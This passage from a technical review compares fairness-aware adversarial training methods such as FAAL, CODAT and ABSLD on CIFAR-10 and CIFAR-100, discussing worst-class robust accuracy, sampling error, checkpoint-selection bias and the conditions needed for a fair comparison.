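FAAL with PGD-AT beat WAT by about three points on both the average and the worst class. CFA's average was one point higher than FAAL's, but its worst class was 7.2 points lower. The comparison seems fair to WAT, since *WAT* reports nearly the same results for a ResNet-18, with an average of 46.04% and a worst class of 30.1%.

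FAAL has a higher average robust accuracy than plain PGD-AT, which is odd because fine-tuning lowered the average. The likely reason is the running average of the parameters, which tends to raise robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe this technique for FAAL and CFA but not for PGD-AT or TRADES. The 20.8-point rise in the worst class is far too large for parameter averaging to be the main cause, but the 1.7-point rise in the average is weak evidence about the effect of class weights.

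On this network, full training gave an average 3.6 points higher than fine-tuning the PGD-AT model, and a worst class 2.6 points higher. That gain probably isn't worth nine hours of training to someone who already has a robust model. Training from scratch takes most of that time anyway, so in that case it makes sense to switch on the weights midway.

The gain was much smaller under a different type of attack, which limits the total length of the change across all pixels instead of the change to each pixel. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), co-written by FAAL co-author Ronghui Mu, reports results for this attack. FAAL with PGD-AT raised accuracy on the worst class from 42.60% to 44.20% and lowered average accuracy from 67.99% to 65.45%.

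### Choosing the settings

The size of τ determines how much average accuracy FAAL gives up to improve the worst class. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a TRADES model with values from 0 to 1 and found, as expected, that larger values favoured the worst class and smaller ones the average. They chose 0.5 as a compromise. The run at τ = 0 is a useful control because it is just two epochs of ordinary adversarial training, so the improvement over that run comes from the class weights and not from the extra training.

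Two experiments in *WAT* suggest that the benefits of stronger reweighting soon shrink or disappear. The setting η controls how quickly WAT's weights change. Raising η from 0.05 to 0.1 improved the worst class by 2.0 points under AutoAttack and lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point. Raising it again to 0.5 improved the worst class by only 1.0 point and lowered the average by 2.1. In the other experiment, which used fixed weights, giving one weak class 15% of the total weight instead of 5% raised worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by just 0.09%, but going from 15% to 25% lowered both. FAAL can put 57.5% of the weight on one class in a single batch. This presumably avoids the same problem because the favoured class keeps changing, so no class has that much weight over the whole run.

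Zhang and colleagues recommend PGD-AT as the base method because they find that TRADES reduces clean and robust accuracy more overall. The clean results support them. When they fine-tuned the large PGD-AT model, clean accuracy was 86.23% with PGD-AT as the base and 83.02% with TRADES, while worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.70% and 36.50%. The robust averages are mixed, since TRADES gave a lower average when the starting model came from PGD-AT but a higher one for the other three large models and for the small TRADES model. For a TRADES model that mainly needs to withstand attacks, TRADES looks like the better base. On the large network, it gave an average robust accuracy of 51.35% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 36.10%, both slightly higher than FRL's.

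FAAL uses AWP instead of the larger perturbation budgets in FRL. FRL multiplies a class's budget by a factor that grows with its errors, up to 16/255, twice the normal limit. Xu and colleagues report that this usually raises the average error on clean images by 1 to 2 points. AWP makes the training problem harder without increasing the images' budget. In each batch, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update from there, and then removes the shift.

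With PGD-AT as the base, adding AWP raised both the average and worst-class scores for all four large models. With TRADES as the base, the results were mixed, and the worst-class score of the large PGD-AT model fell from 36.50% to 32.60%. For the small PGD-AT model, AWP raised the average but lowered the worst-class score by a point even with the PGD-AT base. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger budgets are not necessary, and their scores support that. Testing whether AWP is better than larger budgets would require a version of FAAL that uses them.

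The remaining choice is the loss that sets the class weights. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small network with margin loss, the default, and with cross-entropy. Margin loss improved robust fairness more, so there is little reason to change it.

### A hundred classes

FAAL achieved much less on CIFAR-100. The TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison had an average accuracy of 23.57% under AutoAttack, and 1% for the worst class. Fine-tuning with FAAL raised the worst class to 2%, whichever base they used and whether or not they added AWP, but the average fell to between 21.91% and 23.44%. FRL also reached 2% for the worst class, with an average of 21.11%.

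Training from scratch with FAAL raised accuracy on the worst class to 3%. With TRADES as the base, FAAL's average accuracy was 23.57%, the same as for TRADES alone. WAT also reached 3% on the worst class, with an average of 22.89%, and CFA reached 2% with the highest average, 24.56%. Each class has 100 test images, so the improvement from 1% to 3% means two more images classified correctly. On clean images, FAAL with PGD-AT as the base had a worst-class accuracy of 16%, below the 19% for TRADES.

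The 28 or so classes missing from a typical batch may be part of the trouble. Zhang and colleagues set the margin loss for these classes to −1, so the solver moves weight away from them. This has no effect on training, since the classes have no images in the batch, but it uses up some of the distance that τ allows.

For example, suppose one class has a margin loss of 0.5 and every other class present has a margin loss of 0. If all 100 classes were present, τ = 0.05 would make each image of the hard class count 7.8 times as much as under equal weights. With 28 classes missing and their margin losses set to −1, each image of the hard class counts only 2.4 times as much. The other images in the batch count about 1.15 times as much, so an image of the hard class has roughly twice the influence of any other image instead of eight times.

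These figures come from the published formula, not from an experiment. Losses vary more in real batches, but the effect should always go in the same direction. The default τ on CIFAR-100 is therefore weaker than it looks, unless the calculation leaves out missing classes or the batches are larger or contain every class.

### A test on corrupted images

Zhang and colleagues offer one more experiment to support their assumption that adversarial training overfits to an unknown shift in the classes. They reason that if FAAL protects against unknown shifts, it should also help with changes that were not part of its training. They tested the small networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with common kinds of damage such as noise and blur. The table compares FAAL<sub>TRADES</sub> with plain TRADES, both trained from scratch.

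| Corruption | TRADES average (worst class) (%) | FAAL average (worst class) (%) | Change in worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78.82 (57.26) | 77.42 (62.36) | +5.1 |
| Shot noise | 79.72 (59.14) | 78.31 (63.34) | +4.2 |
| Impulse noise | 75.59 (51.98) | 74.10 (59.08) | +7.1 |
| Brightness | 78.60 (65.86) | 76.62 (65.56) | −0.3 |
| Snow | 76.77 (61.00) | 74.53 (60.86) | −0.1 |
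| Zoom blur | 77.17 (65.16) | 73.26 (60.48) | −4.7 |
| Motion blur | 74.53 (60.30) | 70.77 (52.34) | −8.0 |
| JPEG compression | 80.69 (64.56) | 78.83 (65.60) | +1.0 |
| Pixelation | 80.77 (64.44) | 78.67 (64.88) | +0.4 |

FAAL clearly helps the worst class under noise, makes almost no difference to it under brightness changes and snow, and is clearly worse than TRADES under blur. Its small gains under JPEG compression and pixelation are less than the 2.8 points it gains on undamaged images. FAAL's average is lower than that of TRADES in all nine rows.

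Zhang and colleagues acknowledge FAAL's weakness under blur and suggest that blurring differs too much from the perturbations used in training. They note that FAAL still beats CFA and WAT under blur. Adding AWP helps, and FAAL's worst class then matches or exceeds that of TRADES under everything except the two kinds of blur.

The experiment is a reasonable check of how well FAAL performs on corrupted images, but a weak test of the assumption behind FAAL. FAAL's objective guards against changes in the mix of classes, and CIFAR-10-C corrupts the images without changing that mix. A simpler explanation for the gains under noise is that noise resembles an adversarial perturbation more than blur does.

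## How to judge whether the gap has closed

A gap between classes can seem to shrink for reasons that have little to do with the training method. The test images may happen to suit one model, or the researchers may have picked the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the best results. The gap may also shrink more on the training images than on new ones.

### What a thousand images can show

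CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so an accuracy of p on one class has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), or about 1.5 percentage points when p is near 35%. The model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would then usually be within 3 points of the measured accuracy.

FAAL's main result is well beyond this noise. Fine-tuning the large PGD-AT model raised accuracy on its worst class from 24.4% to 35.7%. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be only 2.0 points, less than a fifth of the 11.3-point rise.

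FAAL's lead over FRL is less clear. Starting from the same model, FRL's worst class reached 33.1%, which is 2.6 points lower. If the models had been tested on separate images, the standard error would be 2.1 points, and a 2.6-point lead could easily be chance. But both models are tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise if they are mostly right and wrong on the same ones. FAAL's lead of 26 images is unlikely to be chance if only one of the two models is right on 100 images (a 63 to 37 split), but it could well be if that happens on 300 (163 to 137). The usual 5% threshold falls at about 175 such images. The actual number can't be worked out from the accuracy scores, and the two models may not even have the same worst class.

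FAAL beat the better of the two FRL settings by 2.0 to 2.6 points on three of the four large starting models and trailed by 0.1 points on the fourth. FAAL therefore seems likely to have a small real advantage, although all four comparisons use the same test images.

On CIFAR-100, worst-class scores of 1% and 3% differ by only two correct images, and their 95% confidence intervals, roughly 0.03% to 5.4% and 0.6% to 8.5%, largely overlap. Measures built on such scores are uncertain for the same reason. Zhi and colleagues propose a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which rises with the relative gain in worst-class accuracy and falls with the relative loss in average accuracy. Their method CODAT scores 2.81 on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, against 1.00 for PGD-AT, but it would have scored 1.03 with one fewer correct image in the worst class.

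Zhao and colleagues report the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100 for this reason. Those ten classes have 1,000 test images in total, so a score near 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Their method scores 5.6% and CFA scores 4.9%, a difference of seven images.

### The lowest class and the best checkpoint

Worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the lowest of ten measured scores, and noise tends to make the lowest score too low. If a model's true robust accuracy were 50% on every class, its lowest measured score with 1,000 images per class would average about 47.6%. This perfectly even model would therefore show a gap of about 2.4 points between its average and its worst class. On CIFAR-100, a perfectly even model with an average of 23.6% would show a worst class of about 13%.

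By this standard, FAAL narrowed the gap on the large PGD-AT model but left it far from closed, at 15.1 points. The gap between the best and worst classes is larger. Jin and colleagues report that the TRADES model, after fine-tuning with FAAL and AWP, scored 77.5% on its strongest class and 35.4% on its weakest. That gap of 42.1 points is only about a fifth smaller than the 53.9 points before fine-tuning.

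Using the test images to choose the best checkpoint inflates the reported worst-class robust accuracy. Zhao and colleagues note that this accuracy fluctuates considerably during training. If it varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 checkpoints will score about 1.9 points above a typical one by chance.

In the main text of the FAAL paper, Zhang and colleagues give one score per model, without error bars or any mention of repeated runs. They say they report "the best results under AutoAttack" for full training, but they don't say which images they used to find the best checkpoint. It is also unclear whether a model's average and worst-class scores always come from the same checkpoint.

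Selection bias matters less for fine-tuning, because two epochs offer few checkpoints to choose from. Zhang and colleagues also took the best results from FRL's 80 epochs, so any bias in that comparison probably favours FRL. The risk is greater in the 200-epoch runs, which offer many more checkpoints.

Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set avoids this bias, but a small set gives noisy scores. With 300 images per class, as in FRL, a class accuracy near 35% has a standard error of 2.8 points. For every method, Zhao and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robust accuracy. Using the same rule throughout stops one method from benefiting from a more favorable rule, but the scores are still biased if the checkpoint is chosen on the test images.

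### From training images to test images

FAAL sets class weights using training images. Jin and colleagues measured the AutoAttack accuracy of each CIFAR-10 class on both training and test images, using an adversarially trained WRN-28-10, a large network. The weakest class differed between the two sets. A method that reweights classes based on training images can therefore give extra weight to the wrong one.

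Jin and colleagues then compared the two sets of class scores for fine-tuned models, using covariance and the Kendall rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Both measures were lower after FRL or FAAL than after ordinary adversarial training. They conclude that explicit reweighting worsens the mismatch, which limits what reweighting can achieve.

The mismatch is a concern, but the comparison overstates it. Covariance depends on how far apart the classes are, so any method that makes them more even will lower it, even if their order stays the same. Rank correlation is also affected, though less, because small random differences decide the order of classes that are nearly level on the training images. Some loss of agreement is therefore expected when reweighting succeeds.

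A more direct check would be to compare the worst class's gain on the training images with its gain on the test images. If the gains are 15 points and 5 points, most of the improvement has not carried over. Jin and colleagues give a related figure for three small networks, though not for FAAL. Average robust accuracy was higher on training images than on test images by 7.53 points for PGD-AT, 6.08 for TRADES and 5.47 for their own method.

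### Penalising the confusion matrix

Jin and colleagues' method uses the confusion matrix, a table of which classes the model mistakes for which. Each column covers one true class and gives the share of its attacked images that receive each wrong label. The method sets the correct predictions on the diagonal to zero, so each column adds up to the error rate of its class. The largest column sum is the worst-class error.

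Their penalty applies to the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Suppose the model misclassifies 60% of cats and makes no other errors. If it labels all those cats "dog", the spectral norm is 0.6. If it spreads them evenly over the nine other labels, the norm is 0.2, although the worst-class error is 60% in both cases. The penalty is therefore strongest when errors concentrate on a few pairs of classes, as they do among the animals in CIFAR-10.

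Jin and colleagues derive it from a bound of this form:

$$\text{worst-class error on new data}\;\le\;\nu\,\|C_{\text{train},\gamma}\|_2+\text{a term for the model and the data}$$

C is the confusion matrix on attacked training images, and γ is the margin by which the right class must outscore the others for an image to count as correct. For ten classes, the factor ν can be as large as √10, or about 3.2. It averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16 in a million randomly generated matrices. But the example with evenly spread errors needs a ν of 3, so random matrices may not be a good guide to real ones. The last term has γ in its denominator, so the bound gives no information at γ = 0, one of the two settings that Jin and colleagues use. The bound is better treated as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

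Training needs a further step, because error counts don't change smoothly with the model's parameters. Once per epoch, the program calculates how strongly each entry of the matrix affects the spectral norm, then uses these numbers to weight a smooth loss on the misclassified images. In effect this reweights pairs of classes, and it still relies on training images, so the method is closer to FAAL than Jin and colleagues suggest.

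The table gives their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, with worst-class accuracy in brackets. Fine-tuning used WRN-34-10, and training from scratch used the small network. The last column is for an ℓ2 attack, which limits the total length of the change. FAAL used AWP in the first two columns and TRADES in the third.

| Method | Fine-tuned from TRADES (%) | Fine-tuned from TRADES-AWP (%) | Trained from scratch, ℓ2 attack (%) |
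|---|---|---|---|
| FAAL | 52.45 (35.40) | 53.93 (37.00) | 64.25 (46.40) |
| Spectral penalty, γ = 0 | 53.46 (36.30) | 54.65 (37.00) | 69.51 (47.50) |
| Spectral penalty, γ = 0.1 | 53.38 (35.60) | 54.49 (37.60) | 69.32 (48.40) |

In the fine-tuning columns, neither method leads by more than 0.9 points, or nine images, on the worst class, so the two are level there. They differ most clearly in their average under the ℓ2 attack, where the spectral penalty is about five points ahead, far more than sampling error could explain.

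The FAAL scores in the fine-tuning columns and the scores for ordinary training from scratch match those of Zhang and colleagues to the last digit. Jin and colleagues evidently copied both sets of scores, so they are not a replication. The ℓ2 scores, the best-class scores and the training times are new. FAAL with AWP took 921 seconds per epoch and the spectral penalty took 997, though a version that reuses attacked images from the previous epoch took 705. The new results are not fully independent either, because the two papers share an author.

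Choosing the penalty strength, α, raises the selection problem again. On the small network, worst-class accuracy was 24.4% at α = 0.2, 33.8% at 0.3 and 30.1% at 0.4. Jin and colleagues used these results to choose 0.3, and they also report the 33.8% as a test score in their main comparison. Worst-class accuracy rose by 9.4 points between 0.2 and 0.3 while the average barely changed, and this result should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

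### CODAT's formula for the weights

CODAT, from Zhi and colleagues, is the closest relative of FAAL among the newer methods. It also trains for the worst class weights within a limit, but it measures their distance from equal weights with the χ² divergence, which adds up squared differences. This gives a formula for the weights, so no solver is needed:

$$w_c=\frac{1}{C}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{L_c-\bar L}{\sigma}\right)$$

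L_c is the loss of class c under attack, L̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses, and η is the limit. Putting these weights back into the objective gives the mean loss plus √(η × variance), so training minimises the average and the spread together. The method uses one loss function both to set the weights and to train the model, which avoids the mismatch between margin loss and cross-entropy in FAAL.

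CODAT's weights are closer to equal than FAAL's. In the earlier example of ten classes with one harder than the rest, FAAL gives the hard class 57.5% of the weight. CODAT gives it 26.4% at η = 0.3, the setting for ResNet-18, and 36.8% at η = 0.8, the setting for WRN-34-10. In both methods, the size of the gap doesn't affect the weights.

However, the formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the mean, which is 1.83 standard deviations at η = 0.3 and only 1.12 at η = 0.8. With ten classes, this can happen once η exceeds 1/9, so both settings allow it. If nine classes are equally hard and one is easier, the easy class gets a weight of −6.4% at η = 0.3 and −16.8% at η = 0.8. Training then makes the model worse on that class, which reduces the variance but helps nobody. Zhi and colleagues require non-negative weights when they state the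 problem, but their solution does not enforce this. Setting negative weights to zero and recalculating the others would fix this flaw.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CODAT reached an average accuracy of 46.57% under AutoAttack and 32.30% on the worst class, compared with 46.80% and 30.90% for WAT. CODAT's 1.4-point lead on the worst class is within sampling error. On WRN-34-10, its worst-class lead over WAT was 3.1 points, with almost the same average accuracy. Zhi and colleagues discuss FAAL but did not run it.

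### Soft labels and hard examples

Two other methods do not adjust the class weights. One of them, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD) by Zhao and colleagues, changes the labels instead. A small network learns from soft labels, which are the probabilities that a larger robust network gives to each class. A temperature setting makes these labels sharper or smoother. After each epoch, ABSLD sharpens the labels of classes on which the small network does badly, which pushes it harder towards the right answer, and smooths the labels of the other classes.

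On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, ABSLD's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.25% on average and 31.00% on the worst class. The method it builds on, with the same teacher but no class temperatures, reached 51.25% and 25.50%. Adding class weights raised the worst class to 31.80%, and adding larger perturbation budgets for hard classes raised it to 35.00%, with an average of 49.17%. Larger budgets helped the worst class more than class weights did here, so they may be more useful than Zhang and colleagues' results with AWP suggest. Zhao and colleagues did not test FAAL.

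Mou, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness is essential for robustness*, work with individual images. Their method, FairAT, identifies hard examples by their high cross-entropy and augments them to make them more varied. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, they report gains of 2.13 points in average robustness and 4.50 points on the worst class. FAAL usually gives up some average accuracy to improve the worst class, so a gain in both would be attractive, but Mou and colleagues did not compare FairAT with FAAL.

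### Conditions for a fair comparison

These methods can't be ranked by their published scores, and the next table shows why. It gives average AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, with worst-class accuracy in brackets, for small ResNet-18-type networks. The last row gives results for the method each group proposed.

| Method | Zhang and colleagues (%) | Zhi and colleagues (%) | Zhao and colleagues (%) |
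|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.38 (12.90) | 47.01 (18.80) | 46.44 (16.80) |
| TRADES | 49.05 (20.70) | 49.52 (24.50) | 48.17 (25.90) |
| WAT | 46.16 (30.70) | 46.80 (30.90) | 45.97 (29.50) |
| Own method | FAAL: 49.10 (33.70) | CODAT: 46.57 (32.30) | ABSLD: 50.25 (31.00) |

The average scores for PGD-AT differ by less than a point, but its worst-class scores differ by 5.9 points, and those for TRADES differ by 5.2. FAAL's 1.4-point lead over CODAT therefore means very little.

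WAT is a better reference point because its results are similar in all three papers. On the worst class, FAAL beat WAT by 3.0 points, while ABSLD beat it by 1.5 and CODAT by 1.4. This is weak evidence in FAAL's favour, since Ruan and colleagues also averaged the model's parameters during training, which tends to help. A proper test would hold such differences equal.

- **Network.** The size and type of network should match, and so should the starting model when the methods fine-tune. FAAL with PGD-AT reached 35.7% on the worst class from one large model and 30.6% from another.
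- **Data.** Extra training images can raise the average without helping the worst class much. Jin and colleagues tested a WRN-28-10 whose training had included a million generated images. It averaged 61.04%, about ten points more than FAAL's fine-tuned PGD-AT model, but its worst class scored only 33.80%.
- **Attack.** A weaker attack can reverse a ranking. In the tests by Zhi and colleagues, CFOL beat FRL on the worst class under a 100-step PGD attack, by 32.3% to 30.6%. Under AutoAttack it lost by 22.1% to 26.4%.
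- **Checkpoint rule.** Every method should use the same rule, applied to images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. The same goes for settings such as τ, η and α.
- **Seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the images. Each method should run with the same set of several seeds, and the results should include the spread.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary. FAAL's fine-tuning runs of two to eight epochs all ended between 34.0% and 35.8% on the worst class, which suggests the method is fairly stable. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, five runs per method give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two methods, which is half of FAAL's 2.6-point lead over FRL. If the standard deviation is 5.2 points, as in the three CFOL runs, the same precision requires 32 runs per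 method. More runs do not reduce the error that comes from having only 1,000 test images per class.
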